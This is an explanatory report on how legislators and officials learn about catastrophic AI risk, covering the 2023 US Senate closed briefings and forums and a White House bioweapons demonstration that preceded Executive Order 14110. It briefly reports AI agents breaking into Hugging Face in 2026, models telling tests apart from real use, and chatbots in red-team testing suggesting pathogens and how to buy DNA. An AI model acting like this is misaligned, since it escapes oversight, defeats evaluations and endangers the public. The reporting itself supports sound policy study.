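# How governments learn about frontier AI risks, and whether briefings change policy

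## How governments learn about AI risk, and what it means for a briefing to work

Frontier AI usually means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. A few companies, mostly American and Chinese, build them. Since 2023 governments have been trying to find out whether these models create catastrophic risks, meaning the possibility of very large-scale harm. Such harm could come, for example, from AI-assisted weapons, attacks on infrastructure or loss of control, in which AI systems act outside human direction and people cannot readily stop them. Legislators and officials get information about these risks from closed briefings, intelligence agencies, demonstrations, expert panels and their own testers. It is hard to establish whether any of this changes policy.

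Developers know most about their own models. According to *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), outsiders mostly do not know a model's training data, the safety problems that came up during its development or the results of internal tests. Companies also have more capable models in-house than the ones they sell. Developers increasingly use those models for AI research, and according to *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (2026), policymakers know too little about them to assess the risks. The main concern on this point in *The Closing Window* (2026) is that a company could train and release a catastrophically dangerous model before any official knows it exists. Companies have legitimate reasons to withhold information, such as trade secrets and security. But according to *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*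 (2025), an industry that studies its own effects can end up far better informed than the public.

A government that wants to catch up can ask the developers, test the models itself or rely on third parties. The developers have money at stake, and testing requires staff and access to the models. Britain tests models through the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), and the US Commerce Department does so through a centre it opened as the US AI Safety Institute and later renamed CAISI, then CAISSI. Bengio and colleagues report that models now more often distinguish a test from real use, so tests could miss a dangerous capability. Independent researchers cannot rebuild a leading model to check a company's claims, because training one costs hundreds of millions of dollars.

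Even developers cannot always predict how a new model will behave, so a company can brief a minister candidly and still be wrong.

### The channels

A briefing is a session, usually closed, where officials or legislators receive information without sworn testimony or a public record. A hearing is a formal committee session with witnesses and normally a transcript. The other channels differ from these, and from each other, mainly in who decides what the audience hears and in what outsiders can check afterwards.

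| Channel | Who controls the content | Who may attend or read | Record left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Closed briefing | The host and the chosen speakers | Invited legislators, officials, staff | Usually none beyond press accounts |
| Classified intelligence | Intelligence agencies | Cleared people, in a secured room | A secret file |
| Public hearing | The committee, through its choice of witnesses and questions | Anyone | Transcript and written testimony |
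| Demonstration | Whoever builds it | A small invited group | Often only participants' recollections |
| Expert report | The authors, within their terms of reference | Anyone, once it is out | The text and its sources |
| Government testing | Government testers, within the access they have | Testers, the developer, selected officials | Internal results, sometimes a public summary |
| Mandatory report | The law sets the questions, the developer writes the answers | The receiving agency, sometimes the public | A filed document |
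| Advocacy meeting | The advocacy group | A legislator or an aide | The group's own notes, sometimes a lobbying register |

Control over a briefing's content matters because the best-informed speakers often have the largest stake in the policy. According to Transformer's *How to fill Congress's AI knowledge gap*, company-sponsored briefings in Congress take the place of independent expertise. Samuel Hammond of the Foundation for American Innovation, a US think tank, gave the publication the example of Nvidia, which employs many people who understand chips but also earns its revenue from chip sales that the government regulates. Companies spend heavily on such contact with government. In 2025, Meta spent $26 million on lobbying, Google $16.5 million, and Anthropic and OpenAI $6 million together.

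### Legislatures and executive agencies

A legislature and an executive agency can differ greatly in their ability to use the same warning. Most legislators are generalists with small staffs. Hammond says aides come to him knowing little more than that their boss "wants to do something on AI". In the United States, Congress's main research and audit agencies lost about a third of their employees between 1994 and 2015, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Creating a Science and Technology Hub in Congress*. The Brennan Center, a law and policy institute, attributes the decline mainly to cuts Congress made to its own budget.

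Agencies also have more direct access to the evidence. They employ the testers and intelligence analysts, while legislators depend heavily on what an agency or company will show them, and separate rules govern who may see secret material. Legislators also have trouble keeping pace, because leading models improve from month to month and a major law typically takes years to pass.

An executive can move much faster than a legislature. *AISN #77* (Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks, 2026) reports that in mid-2026 OpenAI limited the preview of its GPT-5.6 model to selected partners because the US government wanted to assess its capabilities, and that officials had earlier directed Anthropic to restrict access to two of its models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Both happened without a vote in Congress. But the next set of officials can drop such measures. A new, general duty on companies usually needs a statute,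 and so does the money to enforce it.

The contrast is smaller in Britain, where ministers sit in Parliament and civil servants develop more of the policy. Persuading a British minister whose government has a secure majority may be most of what a briefing needs to do to persuade the legislature, but persuading the minister's counterpart in Washington would not be.

### Standing sources of advice

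Congress also has its own research staff. The Congressional Research Service (CRS), part of the Library of Congress, supplies all committees and members with reports, confidential memos and briefings. In the 2024 financial year it answered 75,000 individual requests and wrote 2,500 confidential memos. First Branch Forecast's *CRS, AI, and Congress's Information Problem* points out that these figures measure how busy CRS is but give little indication of whether anyone uses its work. The newsletter also describes how, over many years, CRS became less willing to make judgements. In 2004 managers told staff to be "neutral" in public, and a former analyst, Kevin Kosar, recalls that reaching conclusions became forbidden. This seriously limits CRS's usefulness on catastrophic AI risk, because experts disagree and members need to know whose evidence is better.

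The Government Accountability Office (GAO), Congress's auditor, set up a science and technology team in 2019 with 49 people. When the team was new, the chair of the House science committee told a House hearing that GAO was still far from filling the gap left by an older body. Washington Monthly's *How Congress Got Smart on Tech* (2023) reported that the team had 150 full-time employees, whose subjects included AI, though Transformer in 2026 gave only "more than 100".

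That body was the Office of Technology Assessment (OTA), which Congress created in 1972 after a decade of complaints. The Congressional Research Service's *The Office of Technology Assessment* collects these complaints, including Senator Edward Bartlett's objection in 1963 that committees took their expert advice from the scientists who had conceived a programme and would spend its money. OTA produced about 750 assessments, papers and other products. In 1984 it declined a Pentagon request to withdraw a paper on missile defence. Congress cut off its funding in 1995, and critics called it slow and duplicative.

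Erica Goldman offers another explanation in the Federation of American Scientists' *Demand is the Hard Part* (2026). She argues that too few members of Congress ever used OTA because it never became salient. She draws on research by David Cash, William Clark and colleagues, who found that advice shapes decisions only when it is credible, legitimate and salient, meaning relevant to a choice somebody faces. Her view can be consistent with a 1990 survey, cited in The New Republic's *It's Time to Bring Back Congress's Nerd Squad*, in which half of the responding congressional staff called OTA very useful and nobody called it useless, because committee heads requested the full studies and ordinary members had little occasion to turn to the office.

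The latest revival bill, which five House members introduced on 29 October 2026, tries to fix this defect. Any member could ask for technical help and would get an answer within 14 days, according to MeriTalk's *Bipartisan House Bill Seeks to Revive Congressional Technology Office*. In 2019, the National Academy of Public Administration declined to recommend a revival. The Academy thought a new OTA would remain exposed to the politics that had closed the old one, the American Institute of Physics (AIP) reported, and preferred to strengthen GAO and CRS and add a congressional science adviser. The National Security Commission on Emerging Biotechnology's draft bill, the *Tech CONNECT Act of 2026* (2026), revived the proposal for an adviser's office in July 2026.

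Britain's counterpart is the Parliamentary Office of Science and Technology, which writes short briefing notes for members of both Houses. First Branch Forecast rates it the best of its kind for openness and two-way contact with outside experts. Governments and legislatures also bring in outside specialists temporarily. In the United States, the Horizon Fellowship places technology specialists in Congress and federal agencies, and TechCongress places them in members' offices. Critics object that such schemes often have ties to the industry. The British technology department takes industry staff on year-long secondments, and UK AISI may pay above normal civil service rates.

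The *International AI Safety Report* is the main standing source for many governments at once. It grew out of the 2023 AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park in England, and the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio chairs it. More than 100 experts contribute, over 30 countries and international organisations nominate an advisory panel, and the reviewers include companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. The writers keep full discretion over the text and recommend no policies. The report gives governments a shared account of the evidence and warns of an "evidence dilemma" in which acting early may entrench useless or harmful rules, while waiting for proof may leave people exposed.

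The report's weak point is that it can't keep pace with AI. Bengio, Clare and Prunkl conceded this in *AI is advancing far faster than our annual report can track*, when they began issuing interim updates in 2025. The second edition came out on 3 February 2026, using evidence from before December 2025, and its writers judged that current systems lacked the capabilities for loss of control. In July, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. According to the Hindustan Times' *UN panel raises questions about the way AI models are currently trained*, a UN scientific panel co-chaired by Bengio was reporting on the breach by September, and he said a real system had now met all three conditions for loss of control: goals at odds with what people intended, enough skill to act on them, and surroundings that left room to do so. The two judgements don't strictly contradict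 each other, since people did eventually stop the attack. But a legislator relying on the February edition in August had outdated information.

### From briefing to policy

"The briefing worked" can mean anything from a full room to a changed industry. It helps to separate six steps:

1. Access. People with some power over the decision attend the session or read the report.
2. Changed belief. A listener comes away with a different view of how likely or serious a risk is, or of what would reduce it.
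3. Public position. The listener commits to a view openly, in a speech, a letter or a signed statement.
4. Proposal. Somebody drafts a bill, an amendment, an order or a budget line.
5. Binding decision. A legislature, minister or agency adopts a measure that creates duties or moves money.
6. Lasting effect. The measure still changes what officials and companies do years later, including after a change of government.

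These steps do not always happen in order. A politician may take a public position to satisfy their party or voters without changing their beliefs, and an executive may go straight from a private warning to a binding order. Evidence is also easier to find for some steps than for others. Attendance lists and statutes are written records, while evidence of beliefs comes mostly from people's own accounts.

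OTA's history since its closure shows that reaching one of the later steps doesn't guarantee reaching the next. Members of Congress have repeatedly proposed bills to revive the office since 2019. That year the House voted $6 million for it, but the final spending act included no money. The 1972 statute is still a binding decision because Congress never repealed it, but without funding there has been no office since the closure.

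### Why a law after a briefing proves little

The effect of a briefing is the difference between what happened and what would have happened without it. Nobody can observe the latter, and a policy change that follows a briefing is weak evidence that the briefing caused it.

Suppose a hypothetical parliament has 100 members. In March, a charity privately briefs 20 of them on AI and engineered viruses. In October, the parliament votes 56 to 44 to require developers to report dangerous capabilities. Of the members who were briefed, 16 voted for the law (80 per cent), as did 40 of the other 80 (50 per cent). The charity announces that its briefing raised support by 30 percentage points.

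In January, months before the briefing, newspapers reported that a chatbot had helped a student order restricted DNA, and the scandal prompted both the charity and the health committee to act. The briefing and the law therefore had a common cause. All 100 members got an invitation, but 15 of the 20 who came had already signed a letter in February demanding such a law. If those 15 would have voted for it anyway, the briefing won at most one vote among those who attended, and the law would still have passed 55 to 45 without that vote. The plan to legislate also led to the briefing, because the committee chair already had a draft bill and asked the charity to hold the session to give hesitant colleagues a reason to back it.

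The briefing may still have been useful. An attendee may have rewritten a weak clause or persuaded a colleague who had stayed away, and neither would show in the vote count. A lack of quick results can also mislead. In 1993 OTA published a study of weapons of mass destruction that included a warning about anthrax. According to The New Republic, members of Congress cited it at a hearing in November 2001, after letters containing anthrax had killed people and closed a Senate building. OTA had been shut for six years by then. The letters were a focusing event, a sudden and visible incident that draws political attention to a problem, and they created the audience that the study had lacked. It is still unclear whether the study then changed any decision.

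Some kinds of evidence help show whether a briefing changed policy. A record of members' views before the session shows who was already receptive, and dated drafts show whether a clause came before or after the briefing that supposedly inspired it. Participants' own accounts are less useful, since briefers like to claim credit and politicians like to appear well informed. The better evidence is often confidential. The Committee on House Administration's *Top Takeaways from Full Committee Hearing on the Congressional Research Service* quotes CRS director Karen Donfried promising members in June 2026 that "no one is ever going to know what any of you asked CRS".

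The cleanest remedy would be to choose whom to invite by lottery. In the invented parliament, the scandal and the chair's plans would then affect invited and uninvited members equally, and a large enough difference between the two groups would be hard to explain without the briefing. But a lottery measures the effect on individual members. It can't show whether the law would have passed without the briefing, because there is only one parliament and it votes on the bill once.

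## The US Senate's closed briefings and forums of 2023

In 2023 the leaders of the US Senate tried to teach all 100 senators about AI. OpenAI had released ChatGPT the previous November, and several committees were already holding public hearings. Chuck Schumer, the Democratic majority leader, thought hearings alone would not be enough. He formed a working group with another Democrat, Martin Heinrich, and two Republicans, Mike Rounds and Todd Young. They organised three closed briefings in June and July and nine closed "AI Insight Forums" from September to December. In May 2024 they published a roadmap for legislation.

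In a letter to the U.S. Senate dated 6 June 2023, the four senators listed three questions for the briefings: what AI could already do, where its frontier lay and how America could stay ahead, and how the Pentagon and the intelligence agencies used it. None was directly about catastrophic risk.

### Three briefings

Antonio Torralba, a computer scientist at MIT, gave the first briefing on 13 June. Senators who attended called it "AI 101", according to the Washington Examiner's *'AI 101' briefing draws strong interest from senators*.

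The second, on 11 July, was the first classified briefing on AI for the whole Senate. The speakers included Avril Haines, the Director of National Intelligence, Kathleen Hicks, the Deputy Secretary of Defense, and Arati Prabhakar, who headed the White House science office. About 70 senators came, according to Defense Daily's *Classified AI Briefing to Senators A 'Candid, Wake Up Call,' Schumer Says*, though Rounds told Fox News (2023) that 59 did. Schumer had told fellow Senate Democrats in a 9 July letter that they would learn how the United States was using AI for national security and what its adversaries were doing. The officials' remarks are secret, but senators' comments afterwards suggest that the briefing covered both topics.

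Rounds told Fox News that the session "woke them up", referring to colleagues who had not known how much the military already relied on AI. Eric Schmitt, a Republican, used the word "existential" when talking about military competition with China. Tim Kaine, a Democrat, left with a better idea of what each country could do and said "I didn't walk out more concerned". Young came closest to discussing catastrophic risk when he mentioned that more people might become able to make harmful weapons or substances, but he thought AI mostly accelerated existing threats.

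The Hill's *Senators grapple with response to AI after first classified briefing* (2023) reported that senators left with increased concerns, but its interviews only partly support this. Chris Coons, a Democrat, said he was "more concerned than ever" and that the Senate needed to legislate. Marco Rubio, the senior Republican on the intelligence committee, said he did not yet know enough to understand what Congress would be regulating. Markwayne Mullin, another Republican, had heard a general introduction and warned against overreacting. Elizabeth Warren worried about chatbots giving wrong answers, and Mazie Hirono about AI-made content in politics.

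The most alarming remark came from John Kennedy, a Republican, who said AI could make our lives better "if it doesn't kill us first". But Kennedy had made nearly the same joke to reporters after Torralba's introductory talk in June, so the classified material can't have prompted it.

The third briefing, on 26 July, was about the future of AI. The speakers came from the Energy Department, the National Science Foundation and DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency. Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, said afterwards that they had talked about AI's benefits and "overwhelmingly the need to invest", according to the Washington Examiner's *Senators hear from government officials at Schumer's third briefing on AI* (2023).

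Senators probably heard more about catastrophic risk at a public hearing the day before, on 25 July, when a Judiciary subcommittee questioned witnesses including Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, and Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley. Russell wanted the law to require "safety brakes" that would activate if an AI system broke into other computers or replicated itself, according to Crowell & Moring's *The Future is Here*. The Center for AI Policy praised the senators and witnesses for a substantive discussion of existential risk in *Takeaways From July 25 Senate Judiciary Hearing* (2023).

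### Nine forums

The Senate has not published a full account of the forums. *US Senate AI 'Insight Forum' Tracker* (Miller, 2023) is the most detailed account available, based on attendance lists and interviews with participants. The numbers of outside participants below come from those lists.

| Date (2023) | Subject | Outside participants | Senators reported, besides the four hosts |
|---|---|---|---|
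| 13 September | General opening session | 22 | More than 65 in all |
| 24 October | Innovation | 21 | At least 3 |
| 1 November | Jobs | 15 | No list |
| 1 November | "High impact" uses, such as credit, health and hiring | 16 | No list |
| 8 November | Elections and democracy | 18 | 11 across both sessions that day |
| 8 November | Privacy and liability | 16 | (as above) |
| 29 November | Transparency and copyright | 19 | 5 |
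| 6 December | Risk, alignment and "doomsday scenarios" | 17 | 2 |
| 6 December | National security | 21 | 5 |

Only one of the nine forums focused mainly on catastrophic risk. Besides the hosts, two senators attended at least part of it, Democrats Tammy Baldwin and Alex Padilla. Congressional aides made up more of the audience than usual, and an aide who drafts bills can matter more than a senator who attends briefly. But the large audience from the September forum was not there for this discussion.

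Schumer opened the session by giving each of the 17 participants up to thirty seconds to state their "p(doom)" and "p(hope)", their estimates of how likely artificial general intelligence (AGI) was to end in catastrophe or turn out well. AGI usually means AI that can match people at most intellectual work. Malo Bourgon, who runs the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which has long warned of extinction from AI, put p(doom) above ten per cent. Others said zero. Russell objected that the number depends on what people decide to do, so it shouldn't be forecast like the weather. He also told Miller that the people who said zero were almost exactly those with a financial interest in AI.

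The participants spent the first hour on risks and the second on solutions. They argued more over whether AGI should be the main worry than over whether it was possible. Okezue Bell, who leads a youth technology group, said that several speakers saw work on present harms, such as discrimination and disinformation, as a way to prevent larger ones. Russell thought they spent too little time on solutions, since nobody in the room claimed to know how to control such systems.

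The afternoon forum was on national security. Schumer referred to China or the Chinese government eight times in opening remarks of about 450 words, and most of the industry speakers asked for more public money. Miller thought this was perhaps the least balanced of the forums, with two civil liberties groups and one union among the 21 participants.

Across the first six forums, Miller counted 108 participants, of whom 44 came from industry, nearly 40 from civil society (including think tanks and unions) and 14 from universities. The opening forum, which drew by far the most senators, had one of the most industry-heavy panels. Around 60 per cent of its participants were well-known figures from technology companies, among them Elon Musk, Mark Zuckerberg and OpenAI's Sam Altman.

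### The roadmap and the bills

The Bipartisan Senate AI Working Group published its roadmap in May 2024. Its best-known recommendation was to spend at least $32 billion a year on non-defence AI research and development as soon as possible. The section on innovation is more than four pages long, and the one on safeguarding against AI risks is less than two.

Still, the senators did include catastrophic risk. They asked committees to:

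- work out when the law should require developers to have a model evaluated before release
- estimate how likely AGI is and how large its risks would be
- consider advice on preventing AI-assisted bioweapons
- decide when a model would be so dangerous in an adversary's hands that the government should classify it

The senators also supported funding for the US AI Safety Institute. But most of the verbs in their roadmap are "consider", "explore" and "encourage", and it does not propose a specific duty for developers.

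Congress enacted little of this. The closest match is in the annual defence act passed in December 2024. According to Mintz's *Congress Passes Defense Bill with AI Provisions* (2024), the act requires a Pentagon council to identify AI models that could threaten national security if an adversary obtained them, and to develop ways of preventing that. Most of the other AI provisions promote military use of AI. Congress also set up an AI security centre inside the National Security Agency but left out a national AI research resource that the roadmap had backed, as Axios (2024) reported that month. A later law against AI-made intimate images, which the Federal Bar Association mentions, matches another item in the roadmap but does not address catastrophic risk.

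The main safety bill was the Future of AI Innovation Act, which would have established the AI Safety Institute in statute. Young and Democrat Maria Cantwell sponsored it, and companies supported it. The Commerce Committee also approved the VET Act, which dealt with audits of AI systems. Neither bill had passed by December 2024, and the sponsors of the TEST AI Act were also planning to start again.

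The bills stalled mainly because a few senators could block them. Supporters wanted to attach them to legislation that Congress had to pass, but Axios (2024) reported that a handful of Republicans, including Ted Cruz, prevented this. Cruz saw the bills as an extension of President Biden's approach to regulation. He had earlier tried in committee to replace the Future of AI Innovation Act with a ten-year moratorium on Biden's executive order on AI and anything like it, and no other senator supported him. But after the November 2024 elections, he was about to chair the committee. Schumer said he had agreed with the Republican Speaker of the House to pass AI legislation that year, and that Senate Republicans backed out after the elections.

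More briefings would probably not have solved this, because Cruz's stated objection was to the other party's regulatory programme, and a briefing on AI capabilities does little to address that.

### What the sessions may have changed

Access, the first of the six steps from briefing to policy, is well documented for the early sessions. It is harder to establish whether the sessions changed senators' beliefs, because nobody surveyed them before and after. Cynthia Lummis, a Republican, said after the first forum that she had expected "a nothingburger" and had learned a lot. This is decent evidence that she learned something, because she was admitting that she had been wrong, but it doesn't show whether she came to see AI as more dangerous.

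Many of the public positions and proposals that the sessions might have inspired predated them. In June 2023, before the classified briefing, Schumer included "guarding against doomsday scenarios" in his plan for the forums. Blumenthal and a Republican, Josh Hawley, had already proposed licences for advanced AI by the time most of the forums took place. Amy Klobuchar had introduced bills on AI in political advertising in May and September, before the forum on elections met in November. The four hosts introduced their own bill around the time they announced the second forum. It was mostly about reports and a scheme to reward people who find flaws in AI systems. The National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence had already proposed the $32 billion target in its final report.

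The forums' clearest product is the roadmap. The four senators wrote that experts at the forums had informed it, and without those meetings they would have had less material for a joint document. They might still have published something similar, because they had been working together since before the first briefing. The roadmap counts as a proposal, the fourth step, but a weak one, because in it the senators mostly ask committees to consider or develop legislation and endorse only a handful of existing bills.

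The defence act is a binding decision, but its link to the briefings is weak. Congress passes such an act every year, and lawmakers who worried about China had reason to protect powerful models with or without a forum. The classified briefing may have made them more willing to do so. If so, the briefing helped a measure about foreign theft and misuse, which fits what officials discussed in July 2023. It is much harder to connect any of the closed sessions to a law about loss of control.

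Little of the roadmap's safety programme lasted. The R Street Institute's *AI Policy in Congress Mid-2025* (2025) contrasts a May 2023 Senate hearing, where senators discussed licences and new regulators, with a May 2025 hearing called "Winning the AI Race". The bill for the research resource was stuck in committee again in 2025, according to MeriTalk. The Congressional Research Service's *Regulating Artificial Intelligence* describes a federal approach that still relied largely on existing powers and voluntary commitments from companies.

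### The dispute over closed doors

The working group argued for privacy because AI did not belong to any single committee and because people with opposing interests would speak more frankly without an audience. The senators wanted "an unvarnished discussion" among people who rarely met. Some participants' experience supports this. Mark Surman, the president of the Mozilla Foundation, expected a fight over whether companies should publish their models for anyone to use, but told Miller he was surprised by how little division there was. Young was also surprised by how little the participants disagreed about the role of government.

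But senators were not allowed to ask questions at the first forum, which weakens the argument that people speak more candidly in closed sessions. Warren, who was there, called closed sessions for technology giants a "terrible precedent".

Hickok and Rotenberg (2026) make the fullest criticism in *The Next Senate Leader Must Avoid Closed-Door Hearings on AI*. They belong to the Center for AI and Digital Policy, an advocacy organisation, and had asked Schumer in June 2023 to release the briefing materials and open later meetings. They argue that executives got extraordinary access, that outsiders could not assess the executives' claims, and that secrecy contributed to the bills' failure because the press and public never understood the proposals.

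They are right that there is no public transcript of what participants said, although the roadmap links to their written statements. Without a list of who said zero, nobody can check Russell's remark about financial interests, and if he was right, every senator should know it.

Their claim about the bills is weaker. Senate committees held public hearings on AI throughout the same months, and the immediate obstacle in 2024 was a few Republican hold-outs. Greater public pressure might have made holding out politically riskier, but it might also have hardened the division between the parties sooner.

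### The dispute over funded fellows

Schumer's working group also faced questions about its staff. In October 2023 Politico published *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington*, an article about Open Philanthropy, which was financed mainly by the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna. Open Philanthropy was paying for more than a dozen AI fellows in Washington through the Horizon Institute for Public Service. Heinrich, Rounds and Young each had a Horizon fellow working on AI or biosecurity. So did Blumenthal, whose fellow had come straight from OpenAI. At least two of the fellows appeared in photographs from the first forum.

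Deborah Raji, an AI researcher who spoke at the first forum, feared that the fellows' backers would draw attention to speculative disasters and away from bias, misinformation and lost privacy. Critics also saw conflicts of interest, because Open Philanthropy had given OpenAI $30 million in 2017, Moskovitz had invested in Anthropic, and both companies might gain from licences that smaller rivals could not get. Tim Stretton of the Project On Government Oversight, a watchdog group, said fellows should not draft laws on subjects where their funders have policy interests.

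Horizon's director, Remco Zwetsloot, replied that the fellowship did not pursue particular policies, select for belief in long-term AI risk or direct fellows to particular offices. Open Philanthropy denied any financial motive and argued that rules for the most advanced models would burden OpenAI and Anthropic more than their smaller rivals. Moskovitz promised to put any profit from Anthropic into philanthropy. Heinrich's office said he made the decisions and senior aides supervised his fellow, and Young's office said its fellow did little work on AI. Zwetsloot's denial about selection is not entirely convincing, because Politico found a 2022 Open Philanthropy document that welcomed candidates who shared its interest in global catastrophic risks, though the document also said the programme valued ideological diversity.

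The practice was legal under a 1970 law that lets nonprofits pay such salaries, according to *The truth about how the AI sausage is being made in Washington* (Lazzaro, 2023). The article also reported that five large technology companies spent nearly $69 million on federal lobbying in 2022. Open Philanthropy had set aside nearly $3 million that year for the first group of fellows. AI companies and their former employees had similar access. In December 2023, *Key Congress Staffers in AI Debate Are Funded by Tech Giants* (Bordelon, 2023) reported that companies such as Google and Microsoft were helping to pay for AI staff in Congress through a science nonprofit. Heinrich and Rounds also had fellows from the American Association for the Advancement of Science, whose six AI fellows that year had come from universities, federal agencies and companies including Microsoft, Meta and Google, according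 to *Senator Offices Appoint Technical AI Advisors* (Akin, 2023).

Three of the four senators who wrote the roadmap had a Horizon fellow on their staff, and these fellows may have helped to get AGI and bioweapons into it. But the senators were already interested in the subject, which is a likely reason they wanted such fellows. If the aim was to get Congress to license advanced AI, as the critics suspected, the fellows had little success, because the senators did not recommend licences.

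## A bioweapons demonstration at the White House and the 2023 executive order

In April 2023, two months before the Senate's first closed briefing, White House officials heard a much more specific warning. Rocco Casagrande, a biochemist, carried a small black box into the Eisenhower Executive Office Building, next to the West Wing, to show them that a chatbot could help somebody make a biological weapon. Six months later President Biden signed Executive Order 14110, which contained several measures against that risk. An executive order is a president's written instruction to federal agencies, so Biden didn't need a vote in Congress.

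### The black box

Casagrande had been a United Nations weapons inspector and headed Gryphon Scientific, a biosecurity consultancy. Anthropic hired him to test whether its chatbot, Claude, would give dangerous help with biology. His team spent more than 150 hours posing as bioterrorists, according to Bloomberg's podcast *The Threat of AI-Made Bioweapons* (2024). In the podcast, the reporter Riley Griffin says she heard about the briefing from officials who were there.

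The box was slightly bigger than a Rubik's Cube and held a dozen test tubes of synthetic DNA, which companies make to order. *Biological weapons from AI?* (Chemjobber, 2024), a chemist's blog post, quotes Bloomberg's written article. In that account, Anthropic left Casagrande free to brief the government, and Kevin Esvelt, a genetic engineer at MIT, bought the DNA for one of the pathogens Claude had suggested. Claude had also offered tips on buying it. The DNA could not have infected anyone without skilled laboratory work first, and Casagrande himself called the box a stunt.

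The New York Times' *AI bots told scientists how to make biological weapons* (2026) gives a different version, in which Esvelt asked OpenAI's ChatGPT for help, packed the box himself and had a colleague take it to the White House. The two men may have questioned different chatbots, but this is a guess. Both accounts include a box of unassembled biological material, a chatbot's advice and a White House meeting in 2023. In the podcast, Griffin doesn't name the officials or say whether any of them later worked on the executive order.

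### The evidence behind it

The best public account of the testing is Casagrande (2023), *Written Statement by Rocco Casagrande, PhD, Executive Chair of Gryphon Scientific*, prepared for the Senate's December forum on "doomsday scenarios". His team wrote several dozen questions covering every stage of developing and using a biological weapon. Because chatbots' answers vary, the team asked each question at least ten times. The models often made mistakes or invented things, but they answered almost every question correctly at least some of the time. Versions that simulated models from several months or a year earlier did significantly worse. Casagrande inferred that the next generation would make fewer mistakes, and that models able to "truly aid misuse" might exist within a year.

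A chatbot's correct answer may not help an attacker, because the same information may be in a library. To test this, the think tank RAND worked with Gryphon on an exercise in which small teams planned a biological attack on paper. Teams with a chatbot planned the operational side significantly better than teams with only the internet, but they did no better on the science. Casagrande called this result preliminary because there were few teams. He wrote that nobody had yet run a comparison large enough to measure how much chatbots would help an attacker.

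The box did little to fill that gap. It was good evidence that a person could get a chatbot's advice and then buy the materials, but the buyer was an MIT professor. If he ordered in his own name, a careful seller had good reason to trust him, so his success is weak evidence of a terrorist's chances. The officials also saw no comparable box from someone using only a search engine.

The blogger Chemjobber scornfully compared the DNA to a raw steak and said university libraries would be more useful to an attacker than ChatGPT. The steak comparison goes too far, since companies screen DNA orders because some sequences could help someone rebuild a pathogen. But Chemjobber has a point about the laboratory work, which a box of test tubes leaves out and which is the hardest part for most people. Casagrande's statement doesn't mention the White House visit, so it is unclear how much of his later caution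 the officials heard in April.

### What Biden ordered

Biden signed the order on 30 October 2023. Its text, in the Federal Register (2023), has two main provisions on biological risk.

In one, Biden told the Commerce Department to use the Defense Production Act, a law on industry and national defence, to make companies report on their most powerful models. They had to describe their training plans, their security and the results of their safety tests. Until the government had written guidance on testing, the reports also had to include the results of tests of whether a model made it easier for non-state actors to develop, acquire or use biological weapons, if the company had run any.

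The duty applied to models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. For models trained mainly on biological sequence data, such as DNA, Biden set the threshold at 10^23, a thousand times lower. Specialised biological models are usually much smaller than chatbots and would otherwise have been exempt.

The other provision was about screening orders for synthetic DNA. A seller can compare an order with known dangerous sequences and check who the customer is. Biden gave the White House science office 180 days to write a screening framework. Agencies that fund life-science research had another 180 days to require grant holders to buy only from sellers that followed it. The Department of Homeland Security would stress-test the screening.

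The order used the government's power as a funder but did not legally require every seller to screen orders, so someone without a federal grant could still buy from a company that did not screen.

Biden also asked Homeland Security to assess how AI could help people make biological, chemical, nuclear and radiological weapons. He ordered a study of AI and biosecurity from the National Academies, which advise the government on science.

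### Did the demonstration influence the order?

Griffin thinks the demonstration mattered. Her reporting suggested that these early briefings were "the beginning point of a massive undertaking by government" to rethink biological risk. Her sources had watched the demonstration, so her account is reasonable evidence that it alarmed some of them. The order's screening clause also fits Casagrande's warning that chatbots could direct buyers to sellers with weak checks. In the order, Biden justified screening partly by the danger that AI would make synthetic DNA easier to misuse.

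But officials already had the idea of screening before Casagrande's demonstration. The health department had published voluntary guidelines for DNA sellers in 2010 and updated them in 2023, according to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University. Experts, including the government's biosecurity advisory board, had recommended mandatory screening for decades. Most commercial sellers had already committed to screening through an industry group.

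The reporting clause more closely resembles the voluntary commitments that seven AI companies made in July 2023. In the White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023), the companies promised to test whether their models lowered the barriers to making weapons, helped with cyberattacks or could copy themselves. The executive order covers all three subjects in similar words. The commitments came three months after the briefing, so the box may have influenced them too. But they don't mention DNA screening, and Anthropic, which had paid for Casagrande's tests, was one of the seven companies.

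Anthropic gave the same warning in public. Dario Amodei discussed biological threats at the Senate hearing on 25 July, and the company had raised them at a meeting with the UN Security Council earlier that month, as The Washington Times (2023) reported.

RAND had a more direct way to influence the order's text. In September 2024 Ted Cruz, then the senior Republican on the Senate Commerce Committee (2024), wrote to RAND's president, Jason Matheny, to demand details of its role. Citing Politico, he wrote that RAND staff had given the White House "substantial" drafts and had been especially involved in Section 4, which contains both the reporting and the screening clauses. Cruz's letter is hostile, and much of it accuses the Biden administration of censorship, but RAND did not deny helping. Its spokesperson had described the work as initial recommendations for some provisions.

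RAND's advice and Casagrande's were not fully independent, because RAND had run the planning exercise with Gryphon. Matheny was also one of the trustees who oversee Anthropic. A small group was therefore raising much the same concern with the White House through several channels, which makes it very hard to isolate the effect of one meeting.

The order would probably have included biological risk without the demonstration. The demonstration may have made officials more willing to put an old proposal about DNA sellers into an order on AI, but the public evidence doesn't support a stronger claim. Drafting records, or an account from somebody who wrote Section 4, could settle the question.

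### Screening after the repeal

The White House science office published its screening framework in April 2024. President Trump revoked Order 14110 on 20 January 2025, the day he took office. This ended the Commerce Department's instruction to collect developers' reports. Later that month he told his advisers to review everything agencies had done under the order, according to the Federal Register (2025).

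Trump rejected Biden's AI order as a whole but still wanted the screening part of it. In May 2025 he signed an order on biological research, aimed mainly at dangerous experiments with pathogens, that gave the science office 90 days to revise or replace the 2024 screening framework. In his AI Action Plan that July, he also called for federally funded institutions to use sellers that screen. This suggests that support for screening did not depend on the officials who had seen the box.

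Meanwhile the government lost many of the people who work on biological threats. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported in August that analysts and former experts considered the government drained of expertise. The White House had removed the entire staff of its pandemic preparedness office and closed a National Security Council unit on health security. It revived the office only when Ebola spread in Africa in spring 2026. A White House official told The New York Times that some staff on the council and at several agencies were still working on biodefence.

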